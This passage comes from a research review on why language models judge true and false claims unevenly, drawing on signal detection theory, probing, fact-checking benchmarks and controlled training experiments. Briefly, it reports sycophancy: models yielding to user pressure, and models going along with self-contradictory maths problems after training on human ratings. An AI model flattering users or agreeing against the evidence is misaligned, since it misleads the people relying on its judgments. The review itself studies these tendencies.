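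The number of "no" answers in the last row should be compared with the 12,501 acceptances, because "no, I don't disagree" accepts the clause. Braun instead compares it with the number of rejections in the first row. Models that answered consistently would have said "no" 12,501 times, but these said it less than half as often. In all three reworded versions, all five models moved towards rejecting the proposition, even when rejecting it meant saying "yes". Unless the double negative confused them, this is a leaning towards disagreement, which in a fact-checking test would be a leaning towards "false". The models were given the legal text, so how often the training data states a fact has little bearing on the result.

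A much stronger leaning towards "false" appears in a social media study, *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026). The researchers needed a model to score millions of posts from 0 (not misleading) to 1 (extremely misleading). They tested GPT-5.4 mini, without web search, against 2,159 PolitiFact verdicts, of which 1,958 were false or mostly false and only 201 were true or mostly true.

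The researchers classed a claim as misleading if it scored above a cut-off, which was 0.86 for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.742 for the full-sized GPT-5.4. The smaller model correctly identified 92.3% of the false claims and 52.2% of the true ones, a gap of −40 points. The larger model identified 90.8% and 65.7%, a gap of −25 points. If "not misleading" counts as "true", d′ and c are 1.48 and 0.69 for the smaller model and 1.73 and 0.46 for the larger.

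The model and the cut-off changed together, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving the cut-off. It does show that the gap depends on where the cut-off is set. If the theory's assumptions hold, an unbiased cut-off would have given GPT-5.4 mini about 77% accuracy on both true and false claims. The researchers set both cut-offs using the scores of claims that PolitiFact had rated mostly false.

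The scores also ran high. GPT-5.4 mini gave an average score of 0.66 even to claims that PolitiFact rated fully true, so a cut-off in the middle of the scale would probably have misclassified still more of the true claims. The prompt may be partly responsible. It described the model as a professional fact-checker, and its list of signs of a misleading post included missing context and jokes that readers might take seriously, which can also make a true claim misleading.

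The choice of claims may also matter. True and mostly true claims checked by PolitiFact averaged 0.73, while 2.5 million posts with no fact-checking note averaged 0.47. Many ordinary posts make no factual claim, which must explain some of the difference. But the model may also treat a claim as doubtful because it resembles those that fact-checkers examine.

Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, suggests that one model has learned such a default. The study had LLaDA-8B judge AVeriTeC claims with evidence supplied. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in all the positions of a text gradually instead of writing from left to right. Devasier first forced wrong verdicts on the model and had it write justifications for them. Devasier then hid words that gave the verdict away, such as "true" and "refuted", and had the model choose a verdict from the faulty justification.

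LLaDA-8B was then right about 17.2% of the supported claims and 73.4% of the refuted ones, so it called most claims of both kinds false. With justifications written by human annotators, it was right 97% of the time. Devasier suggests that when the model has little evidence, it defaults to an assumption, probably from pretraining, that claims under scrutiny tend to be false.

Devasier also gives a simpler explanation for part of this. The hidden words did not include "hoax" or "fake news", so justifications for "false" kept some of their strongest signals, while justifications for "true" lost most of theirs. On the true claims, the model may just have been following the misleading text. The refuted claims are better evidence that the model defaults to "false", because it mostly gave that answer even though the text usually argued for "true". A test with no justification or evidence would be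 more convincing.

### Truth bias and reasoning models

Research on lie detection has a name for the opposite leaning. Truth bias is the tendency to judge a statement honest whether or not it is, and researchers measure it as the share of statements that a judge calls truthful. In a test with equal numbers of true and false statements, this is the true-false gap in another form:

gap = 2 × (share judged true) − 1.

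A truth bias of 80% therefore always means a gap of 60 points, so citing the truth bias does not explain the gap.

Markowitz and Hancock reported in 2024 that early chatbots judged between 67% and 99% of statements truthful. For a later comparison, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, gave models 200 hotel reviews, half of them honest and half invented, and asked whether the writer was lying. They compared models trained to reason step by step before answering with ordinary models from the same companies. These are the averages over three prompts, with the gap calculated from the formula:

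| Company | Ordinary model: judged truthful | Gap | Reasoning model: judged truthful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 90.8% | 82 points | o3: 54.5% | 9 points |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 66.8% | 34 points | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 44.8% | −10 points |
| DeepSeek | V3: 55.3% | 11 points | R1: 78.7% | 57 points |

The reasoning models averaged 59.3% and the ordinary ones 71.0%. Barkett and colleagues propose that working through intermediate steps interrupts a model's tendency to accept claims as true. The results for two of the companies fit this explanation, but DeepSeek's reasoning model accepted claims far more readily than its ordinary one. Three pairs of models are too few for the average to show much about reasoning in general.

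When the prompt only asked whether the writer was lying, o3 correctly judged about 75% of honest reviews and 59% of invented ones, while Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly judged 92% and 33%. The two models were almost equally good at telling honest reviews from invented ones (d′ of 0.90 for o3 and 0.97 for Claude 3.5 Haiku), but Claude 3.5 Haiku leaned much more toward judging reviews honest (c of −0.92, compared with −0.22 for o3). These figures are rough because there were only 100 reviews of each kind, but nearly all of the difference between o3's 16-point accuracy gap and Claude 3.5 Haiku's 59-point gap comes from this leaning.

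Small changes to the prompt shifted the leaning again. Telling the models that the text might be deceptive changed o3's gap from 16 points to −1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 59 to 31. Telling them that exactly half the texts were deceptive reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's gap to 11 points, but with that prompt it was barely better than chance at distinguishing truthful from deceptive reviews.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes truth bias from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what its user appears to think. Barkett and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 and R1 as sycophantic, but the person asking about a hotel review has expressed no opinion for the model to agree with. *Agentic Scaffolding* reports that when users do apply pressure, reasoning models give in about as much as ordinary ones.

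The clearest case of a leaning that moves on its own comes from newer models. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, judge 700 statements from court transcripts, interviews about cheating, hotel reviews and other sources. The models first received passages from the literature on one of seven theories of deception, such as truth-default theory, which holds that people normally assume others are honest, or the verifiability approach, which holds that liars avoid details that can be checked.

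Accuracy was 54.5% with the passages and 54.6% without, and the choice of theory made little difference. But models that had read about truth-default theory judged 88.1% of the statements truthful, compared with 32.2% for those that had read about the verifiability approach. If half the statements were honest, accuracy was 76 points higher on honest statements than on dishonest ones with truth-default theory, and 36 points lower with the verifiability approach. The models could hardly tell honest statements from dishonest ones, so their verdicts depended mostly on which theory they had just read about.

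Judging whether a stranger is lying about a hotel differs from judging whether Lima is the capital of Peru, because the model usually has no stored fact about the stranger's stay to draw on. Honest and invented reviews are each one person's account, and neither is likely to be common in the training text. Accuracy gaps of 50 points or more can therefore evidently arise without any difference in claim frequency.

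### Whether a leaning is itself learned from the text

Defenders of the frequency view can reasonably reply that the training text is the obvious source of the leaning. Most of what people write down as fact is true, or at least they believe it is. A model trained to predict such text might come to treat any fluent statement as probably true. According to Barkett and colleagues, Markowitz and Hancock argued that the truth bias they found had probably emerged in pretraining.

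Some older evidence suggests that a model's "beliefs" follow the text in this way. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* describes an experiment in which Kassner and colleagues trained a model on an artificial collection of logically related statements. Whether the model came to accept a fact depended strongly on how often the text stated it, and much less on reasoning from the other statements.

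Devasier's suggestion would extend the reply to models that lean towards "false". Claims that appear next to a fact-checker's verdict are usually false, so a model could learn to default to "true" for encyclopedia-like sentences and "false" for anything that looks like a rumour. That might be why GPT-3.5 accepted so many of KaBLE's false claims and so few headlines, whether true or false.

This explanation also involves the training text, but it differs from that of Yao and colleagues, who attribute errors on false claims to the rarity of those particular claims. A learned default depends on how often statements of a given kind are true. It would apply equally to two similar-looking claims, even if one appeared a thousand times in the training text and the other never appeared.

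Signal detection theory also shows a weakness in the original argument, which is that the rarity of claims alone cannot determine the direction of the gap. Suppose the model's evidence for a claim comes from how often it appears in the training text. If true claims are more frequent than false ones, the two curves move apart and d′ rises, which improves accuracy on both kinds unless the threshold moves too. Now take an obscure true claim and a false claim that nobody has ever stated. The evidence for both is close to zero, so the model will judge both the same way, and its default determines which one it gets right. The gap is positive if the default is "true" and negative if it is "false".

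Pretraining cannot be the only source of a model's leaning toward "true" or "false". DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same pretrained model and then trained them further in different ways. R1 judged 79% of a set of hotel reviews truthful, while V3 judged 55% of the same reviews truthful. The frequency of anything in the pretraining text cannot account for that difference. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* provides further evidence. It gave models self-contradictory mathematical problems, and GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning setting, went along with 36% of them. Training on human ratings of answers made models more likely to go along with such problems, presumably because raters tend to like getting an answer.

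## The view that refuting a claim needs different knowledge from confirming one

A model can confirm a true claim by recalling it, but to reject a false one it needs to know a fact that contradicts it, because its training text usually contains no statement that the claim is false. On the refutation view, models do worse on false claims because they often don't know such a fact. This view explains why a model might have less evidence about false claims, whereas a bias towards answering "true" or "false" affects its answer when it has little evidence.

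### When one answer rules out another

A model can use the fact that Paris is the capital of France to reject the claim that London is, because a country normally has one capital. But it can't use the fact that a person has visited Rome and Cairo to reject the claim that they have visited Lima, unless it has also learned that the list is complete or that the person has never been to South America.

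Database researchers face the same problem. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) reviews how to tell what is missing from large collections of facts such as Wikidata. In its example, the only citizenship a small collection lists for Marie Curie is Polish, and someone asks whether she was an Australian citizen. The closed-world assumption treats anything missing from the collection as false, so the answer is no, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. The open-world assumption is safer, but under it a collection of positive facts can never give the answer "no".

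One compromise is to treat a list as complete if it has at least one entry. This gives the right answer about Australia, but it would also reject Curie's French citizenship and Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which are real but missing from the example. According to Razniewski and colleagues, the compromise works very well for facts with one or a few answers, such as where a person was born. Predicting whether someone had more spouses than the collection listed remained hard. A long Wikipedia page was a good sign that the list of facts about a person was complete.

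People can also have two nationalities, so knowing that Shakira is Colombian is not quite enough to reject the claim "Shakira is Canadian". Even when only one answer can be correct, a model has to use that restriction to reject the others, and it may instead accept both the old and updated versions of a fact.

### Events that never happened

Direct contradictions are especially scarce for events that never happened. Hardly anyone has written that no volcano has erupted in Massachusetts. Razniewski and colleagues point out that the number of true negative statements is practically infinite. For example, Stephen Hawking studied at four institutions and did not study at thousands of others. Encyclopedias mostly contain positive statements, and the denials in newspapers and blogs mainly concern things people did not do or say.

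Writers deny false claims that readers might otherwise believe. For example, a Wikipedia edit replaced Marie Curie with Martin Heinrich Klaproth as the discoverer of uranium, and people ask search engines why Hawking never won a Nobel Prize. A model's training data is therefore much more likely to include a denial of a popular mistake than a denial of a newly invented event.

Without a denial, the model has to reason from absence: if the event had happened, its training text would probably have mentioned it. Let p be the probability that the event happened, before considering what the model remembers, and let s be the probability that the model would have stored the event if it had happened. If the model never "remembers" events that did not happen, then

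P(happened, given no memory) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)].

With even prior odds (p = 50%), this simplifies to (1 − s) / (2 − s).

Suppose a claim says that Usain Bolt came out of retirement to race at the Tokyo Olympics in 2021. Newspapers around the world would have reported this, so s, the chance that the model would remember the event if it had happened, might be 95%. If the model has no memory of it, and the claim started at even odds, the probability that it happened is 0.05/1.05, or about 5%. For a claim about a rave in a small town, s might be only 10%, which gives 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. The model should therefore call the claim about Bolt false and decline to judge the claim about the rave.

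Suppose also that nobody has written that either event happened. Both claims then have a frequency of zero, so the difference between 5% and 47% comes entirely from s. The refutation view therefore predicts that accuracy on false claims depends on how well documented the subject is, not on how often the training text states the claim.

Documentation is only an approximate guide to s, because a sensational event in an obscure town could make the news everywhere. *Shades of Zero* (2025) discusses a related problem called reporting bias: people have more reason to write about unlikely events than about ordinary ones, so unlikely events may be over-represented in text. Unlikely claims also start with a lower p. With a prior of 1% and s at 10%, the probability that the event happened is only 0.9%, and nearly all of the doubt comes from the prior. A low prior may be enough to reject an eruption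 in Massachusetts, but it isn't a reason to reject a rave, which is an ordinary event.

Reasoning from absence could not have helped GPT-4o with the news study's invented events from mid-2024, because s is zero for any event after the training cutoff.

The same arithmetic predicts a true-false gap. Suppose a model says "true" when it remembers the event. When it doesn't, it says "false" if the probability that the event happened is 10% or less, and otherwise withholds a verdict. With equal numbers of true and false claims, the results are:

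| Chance of having stored a real event (s) | Probability it happened, given no memory | Reply without a memory | Accuracy on true claims | Accuracy on false claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | No assessment | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 10% | 47% | No assessment | 10% | 0% | 10 points |
| 50% | 33% | No assessment | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| 80% | 17% | No assessment | 80% | 0% | 80 points |
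| 95% | 5% | "False" | 95% | 100% | −5 points |

The gap grows as documentation improves, until the model would have stored nearly every real event of that kind. The gap then disappears, because having no memory of an event is good evidence that it did not happen. Real claims vary in other ways, so the change would be more gradual. But the prediction for famous subjects still differs from that of the frequency view, under which a gap should appear wherever true claims are much more common than false ones.

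To reason this way, a model also needs some idea of what it would have stored. People can judge what they themselves would have remembered. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* describes an experiment in which people memorised a list of names. They were more confident in judging whether their own name was on the list than in judging other names, both when it was there and when it was missing, because they knew they would have remembered it. The familiarity signals that Ferrando and colleagues found might give a language model a rough substitute. However, GPT-4o's guesses after empty searches suggest that a model can also treat a lack of reports as evidence when it has little reason to expect any.

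*AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models a document and a copy with parts removed, and they struggled to identify what was missing even though they did not have to rely on memory. Comparing two documents is a different task from judging a claim, but it should be easier for a model than working out what is missing from its training data.

### Questions with "not" in them

Rejecting the claim that Paris is the capital of Spain involves recalling that the capital is Madrid and using that to rule out Paris. Current models are unreliable at a related task. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any city but Madrid would be a reasonable answer. The eight models repeated their original answer 37% to 71% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52%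 of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%.

Models with downloadable weights were more likely to repeat an answer when they were more confident in it. If they were using the answer to determine what to exclude, one would expect greater confidence to make them less likely to repeat it. Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of four of these models and found that the negation weakened the original answer, such as "Madrid", and strengthened a favoured alternative of the same type, such as "Paris". When the negation didn't weaken the original answer enough, the model still output it.

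This is only indirect evidence about how models judge claims. The questions are odd, and some models may have treated "not" as a mistake. They also ask the model to produce an alternative, whereas a model judging a claim is given one to check. Razniewski and colleagues cite an earlier study in which language models wrote "Lions live in the ocean" but answered "No" when asked whether lions live there. Evidently, a model can reject a false statement that it would produce in another task.

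### Probes for true, false and neither

Some researchers have looked for separate signs of truth and falsehood inside models. They use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes while reading a text. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained probes to sort statements into three groups. If K is the model's stored knowledge, a statement φ counts as

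- true if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- false if P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ
- neither if both probabilities are below their thresholds, ζ and ξ.

These definitions fit the refutation view well, because they count a statement as false only if the model lacks support for it and has support for its negation.

The study covered 16 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, all released in 2024, with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters. Its three datasets contain 22,655 statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. About half are negated, such as "The city of Riga is not located in Estonia." To create statements that the models could not have learned about, the researchers invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

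For each model and dataset, the researchers trained one probe to separate true statements from all others, one for false statements and one for "neither", then combined the three scores into probabilities. Many earlier probes used only the end of a statement, but these used the whole statement and located the words that carried the signal, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia." The method can also leave a statement unclassified when the evidence is unclear.

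Without that option, the combined probes scored 0.96 on cities, 0.87 on words and 0.79 on medicines, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The difference between cities and medicines fits the refutation view. A city is normally in one country, but a medicine can treat several diseases, so knowing one use does not rule out another. However, the scores combine all three groups of statements, and medicines may be less familiar to the models.

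Some of the medicine labels may also be wrong. The researchers took each medicine's uses from the first sentence of its database entry and made false statements by pairing the medicine with diseases not listed there. This closed-world assumption could label a real use as false if that sentence omits it.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models encode truth and falsehood asymmetrically. Each probe finds a direction in the model's internal activity along which the probe's signal grows. The "true" and "false" directions were less opposed than they would be if falsehood were just the opposite of truth, which would give a cosine similarity of −1. The effective rank of the two directions, a measure of how many independent dimensions they span, averaged 1.93, whereas directions along a single line would give a value close to 1.

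This is weaker evidence for the refutation view than it may seem, because the way the probes were trained could produce the same result. Suppose a model represents truth and falsehood as exact opposites and separately represents whether it recognises the names. The "true" probe has to exclude invented names, so its direction will combine truth with familiarity, and the "false" probe's direction will likewise combine falsehood with familiarity. Because both directions include familiarity, they cannot be exact opposites. If familiarity had as much weight as truth, they would be at right angles.

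An asymmetry also doesn't show which kind of statement is harder to judge. A successful probe shows that a model's internal activity contains information related to truth, but the model may not use that information in its verdict. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad asked the models directly, the answers tended to favour one label. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, output "false" too often. Part of a true-false gap could therefore arise when a model turns stored information into an answer.

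The researchers also tested whether the directions influence what a model writes. Changing the model's internal activity along the "true" direction just before the end of a statement affected the probability of the correct ending more than that of a random one, so the model seems to use this direction when completing facts. But they did not test the "false" direction this way, and completing a statement is a different task from judging whether it is true.

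Probes also cannot show how a model recognised a false statement, because the same signal could come from a contradicting fact, from reasoning about the absence of supporting information or from an unusual pairing of words. The researchers acknowledge that their labels reflect what is true in the world, which may differ from what a model has learned. For example, a model that has learned nothing about Bissau has no stored information to contradict the claim that the city is in Congo.

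### Searching for evidence against a claim

People who check claims by searching the web have a similar problem. In *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023), annotators checked 661 claims from 94 ChatGPT answers. An automatic search supplied five passages for each claim, and the annotators searched by hand if these were not enough. They had to for 76 of the 159 false claims (48%) and 125 of the 472 true ones (26%).

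Wang and colleagues suggest that automatic search is poor at finding rare information and evidence about false premises. They also note that there may be no text that directly states the required fact. For example, finding out whether Aristotle used a laptop requires combining the dates of his life with the history of computers.

Among the passages for claims that needed no further search, 690 fully supported a claim and 150 refuted one. Much of this difference reflects the larger number of true claims. Averaged over all claims in the set, there were about 1.5 supporting passages per true claim and 0.9 refuting passages per false claim.

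The study also tested automatic verifiers and reports that all of them did worse on false claims. That conclusion depends on the measure used, F1, which combines the share of false claims a verifier catches with the share of its "false" verdicts that are right. When false claims are rare, even a few mistakes about true claims can make many of the "false" verdicts wrong. Random guessing had an F1 of 0.56 on true claims and 0.27 on false ones, although it was right about a larger share of the false claims than of the true ones.

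These are the results for four verifiers that used web pages as evidence:

| Verifier | F1, true claims | F1, false claims | Accuracy on true claims | Accuracy on false claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned LLaMA | 0.84 | 0.47 | 80% | 56% | 24 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.81 | 0.46 | 74% | 62% | 12 points |
| Perplexity.ai | 0.83 | 0.53 | 73% | 76% | −3 points |
| GPT-4 with Google search | 0.79 | 0.63 | 71% | 80% | −9 points |

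The two verifiers that caught the most false claims judged them at least as accurately as true ones, as did GPT-4o with search results in the later news study. Evidence against a false claim may be harder to find, but a capable model with search results can still reach this accuracy, perhaps partly by labeling claims false too readily.

### How much of a handicap remains

On the matched pairs of true and false statements that Suzgun and colleagues built for KaBLE, newer models on average judged the false versions as accurately as the true ones. If models generally lacked the knowledge needed to refute claims, they should have done worse on the false versions. Any such disadvantage must therefore be small for subjects as well documented as these.

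KaBLE is a fairly lenient test of refutation, however, because a model can pass by answering "Undeterminable" without knowing anything that contradicts the claim. If the false version of a claim changes only a number, a model that remembers the right number can reject any other. The averages combine such claims with ones that could have several right answers.

The refutation view also predicts little or no gap for famous subjects, because models have learned many facts that contradict false claims about them, and failing to recall a claim is usually good evidence that it is false. False claims should still be harder to judge for moderately documented subjects, especially when one true answer does not exclude another. For example, a model might have learned several of the towns where a minor band has played and still have no good reason to reject a false claim about another.

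## Whether verdicts change when frequency changes and truth does not

In ordinary text, the true version of a claim is nearly always the more common one, so the news study could not separate truth from frequency. Some researchers have separated them by controlling a model's training data. Others have studied often-repeated falsehoods, or counted how often names and facts appear in publicly searchable training datasets.

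### Teaching models invented facts

Davidson and colleagues used a language model to invent 150 facts in six areas, such as medicine and politics. In one, a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The invented facts could not have appeared in the models' earlier training data, so the researchers controlled how often each model was trained on each claim. They produced ten differently worded sentences for every fact and trained eight models on them, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. After six passes through the sentences, for example, a model had been trained on each claim 60 times.

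The training text contained only statements. The researchers then tested recall by asking what cures the disease, and tested the ability to check an answer by asking whether Hoibalbali is the cure. They asked the checking question in two forms, whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a model could not succeed just by agreeing.

All eight models learned to check the facts before they could recall them, and a model could be well above chance at checking while its recall was still close to zero. With more repetition the difference usually disappeared, though not completely in the smaller Phi-4 model. When the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts, recall collapsed, but checking declined slowly and then levelled off. This final level was higher in the larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts.

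The researchers also asked the models whether Hoibalbali cures real diseases such as malaria, which the training text neither stated nor denied. Accuracy on these control questions stayed close to its level before training. Repetition made the models accept the repeated claim, but it did not make them much more likely to accept other claims about the same drug. This suggests that the frequency of the claim matters, not just familiarity with the drug's name.

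In the last part of the experiment, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one and continued training. The models then gave the new answer when asked for it, but when asked to check each answer, they judged both the old and the new one correct. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state and point out that nothing in the training sentences indicated that the old answer no longer held.

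The old answer is in effect a false claim that appeared many times in the models' training data, and they accepted it. This supports one half of the frequency view, that repetition makes a model more likely to accept a claim. But it goes against the other half, Yao and colleagues' argument that models misjudge false claims because those claims are rare. Here a false claim was hard for the models to reject because it had been common.

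The refutation view also fits the result, since nothing in the text ruled out the old answer. Some diseases have two cures, so accepting both answers isn't always clearly a mistake. Because the researchers report balanced accuracy for checking, the experiment cannot show whether the models had a true-false gap on the invented facts.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues could not control the training text of the leading models, so they chose subjects that differ in how much people write about them. They used closing values of the S&P 500 share index (heavily covered), scores of NBA basketball games (less covered) and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers (hardly covered after the draw), all from 2002 to 2024. They made a false version of each fact by changing the index by up to 2%, the basketball scores by 1 to 10 points, or two of the five lottery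 numbers by up to 20.

For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 could produce the score about 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of the right scores and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, a gap of −8 points. The margins of error are 6 and 5 points, so the gap may not be real.

Across all three subjects and all years, the same model accepted 82% of the right versions but rejected only 64% of the wrong ones. Davidson and colleagues do not list the two rates for each subject, but we can estimate them. They report how often GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were both wrong about the same claim, and how many times higher this was than chance would predict. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the product of the two models' error rates, and the square root of that product is a typical error rate for the pair.

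| Subject | Right versions accepted | Wrong versions rejected | Gap (calculated before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share index | 96% | 90% | 5 points |
| Basketball | 87% | 73% | 14 points |
| Lottery | 75% | 46% | 29 points |

The frequency view predicts a smaller gap when the true claims are rare. Here the gap was more than five times as large on the lottery as on the share index.

A bias towards answering "true" explains this more easily. Discrimination (d′) falls from about 3.0 on the share index to 0.6 on the lottery, so the same bias produces a larger gap there. If the bias had stayed at its share-index level (c = −0.21), the lottery gap would have been about 16 points. The rest comes from a stronger bias on the lottery claims (c = −0.38). Withheld answers did not contribute to the gap, because no model declined to check a claim, although several often declined to produce the lottery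 numbers themselves.

The comparison is limited because nobody counted how often these facts appear in the training text, and the wrong versions may not have been equally hard to spot. For example, a 2% error in a share index is easy to miss unless the model has memorized the figure.

Two replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro show how a model may judge a claim when it has no evidence about it. In one, the model reasoned that lottery numbers in such prompts usually match the historical record, and accepted them. In the other, it reasoned that numbers this specific were probably invented as a test, and rejected them.

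The researchers call the difference between the two rates "affirmation bias". It is the same quantity as the true-false gap. They measured it at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through before it answers:

| Model | Low effort: right accepted / wrong rejected | Gap | Medium effort: right accepted / wrong rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82% / 64% | 18 | 90% / 61% | 29 |
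| GPT-5.4 mini | 71% / 54% | 18 | 91% / 43% | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 49% / 29% | 20 | 69% / 17% | 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% / 83% | −1 | 86% / 84% | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% / 75% | 14 | 90% / 77% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 78% / 56% | 22 | 63% / 63% | 0 |

Raising the reasoning effort widened the gap for GPT-5.4 mini from 18 points to 49 and removed it for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Reasoning effort cannot change how often a claim appeared in a model's training text, so this is probably the best evidence from recent models that something other than frequency can create or remove a large gap. GPT-5.4 nano may have misinterpreted the question, since at low effort it accepted 71% of the wrong versions and only 49% of the right ones.

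Developers made the smaller models in each family by distillation, training them to imitate a larger model. The gap grew from −1 to 14 to 22 points as the Gemini models got smaller, but in the GPT-5.4 family it was 18 points in the largest model and barely changed in the smaller ones.

The researchers ran a real-world version of the update experiment using the Billboard Hot 100, which changes every week. They asked models whether a given song held a given rank in a given week. Some false claims named a random song from near the top of the chart, and others named the song that held the same rank a few weeks earlier or later. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, the odds of rejecting the song from a nearby week were roughly 40% lower than for a random song, and the difference was greatest when the song was only one week off. The training text had presumably linked that song with that rank, but for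 a different week. However, a claim that is off by only a few weeks is also harder to judge, regardless of how often it appears in the training text.

### Equal numbers of right and wrong answers

A true claim can be more common than any single false one even if people write falsehoods as often as truths. Suppose 100 pages name Lima as the capital of Peru and 100 pages name a wrong city. If the mistakes are spread evenly over ten cities, each wrong city appears on ten pages, so Lima is ten times as common as any one of them.

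*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) shows that variety among wrong answers can mislead researchers. Suppose half the answers in the training text are right, the other half are split evenly among N wrong forms, and a model simply reproduces these frequencies. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/N, which is 0.05 if there are ten forms. In a test that compares the right answer with one wrong answer, the model will then appear to favor the truth, when it has only copied the proportions in the text.

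Krestnikov therefore compared the right answer with all the possible wrong answers together:

share = P(right) / [P(right) + sum of P(wrong) over all the wrong forms].

A model that only matches frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take.

Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems written out step by step. Each problem appeared twice, once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the training text, while in another every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

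| Parameters | Random errors: share on the right answer | Random errors: right answer against the one error in the text | Consistent false rule: share on the right answer, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 49.3% |

When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model assigned 59.0% of the probability to the right answer. It favored the truth at equal frequency, but only modestly, and the comparison with a single error makes this preference look three times as large. Small models spread some of their probability over answers that never appeared, so their low shares for the right answer don't mean that they favored wrong ones. In a similar test, even a 3.5-million-parameter model trained on error-free text assigned only about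 64% to the right answer.

Models of every size showed no preference for the truth over the consistent false rule. Making the false rule more common than the right one shifted their preference toward false solutions. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, it preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

Random errors had less effect. With two random errors for every right solution, a model that simply matched frequencies would give the right answer 33.3%, and the 86-million-parameter model gave it 44.9%. With four errors, the figures were 20% and 36.1%.

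Another of Krestnikov's experiments shows that the number of forms can easily distort a result. In the smallest model, going from one false rule to two raised the share of pairs in which the model preferred the right answer from 47% to 79%, but the share on the right answer barely changed (47.9% and 47.8%). In an earlier version of the work, Krestnikov treated that jump as evidence that models favour explanations that are easier to compress, but has since withdrawn the argument.

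The result for consistent errors also held in Wikipedia text. Krestnikov replaced names throughout, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo", and mixed the altered paragraphs with equal numbers of originals. The models preferred the true version in 46–49% of pairs. The one exception among the maths experiments was a consistent rule that made only the first multiplication wrong. With that rule, the model with 86 million parameters preferred the right answer 55.6% of the time, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

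Larger models, with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, assigned the right answer a probability of about 55–57% when the errors were random and about 50% when they followed a consistent rule. When one digit in the problem determined which error appeared, so that the model could learn to predict the error, the probability of the right answer fell to 43–45%. The right answer was still more probable than the particular error that the digit picked out, so the drop does not quite mean that the models favored the false answer. It may just reflect greater uncertainty about the arithmetic.

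These experiments measure the probability a model assigns to an answer, not whether it labels a claim true, and even the largest model is tiny by current standards. They do suggest why an individual true claim tends to be more common than an individual false one: people who are right agree with each other, while those who are wrong often make different mistakes. Popular myths are an exception, because everyone who believes one makes the same mistake.

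### Popular misconceptions

Researchers noticed early on that models repeat popular myths. TruthfulQA, a test from 2021, asks questions that invite a common misconception. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) gives the example of the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. It calls such errors "imitative falsehoods" because models pick them up from the training text. *DISCO* (2025) mentions a question about which company makes the objectively best razor. Models often answer "Gillette", probably because of advertising slogans.

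TruthfulQA's results are consistent with the idea that repetition makes a model more likely to accept a falsehood, but they don't test it, because the questions come without a count of how many pages repeat each myth and how many correct it. An updated version has 791 questions, each with a choice between the best right answer and the best wrong one, which is closer to a matched pair. But the test has been public for five years, so a 2026 model has probably been trained on both the questions and the answers.

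In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what is true from what sounds true. They used OLMo3, an open model with public checkpoints from many points in pretraining. They showed the model labeled examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then had it judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than a year there. A model that relies on how true a claim sounds should misjudge both.

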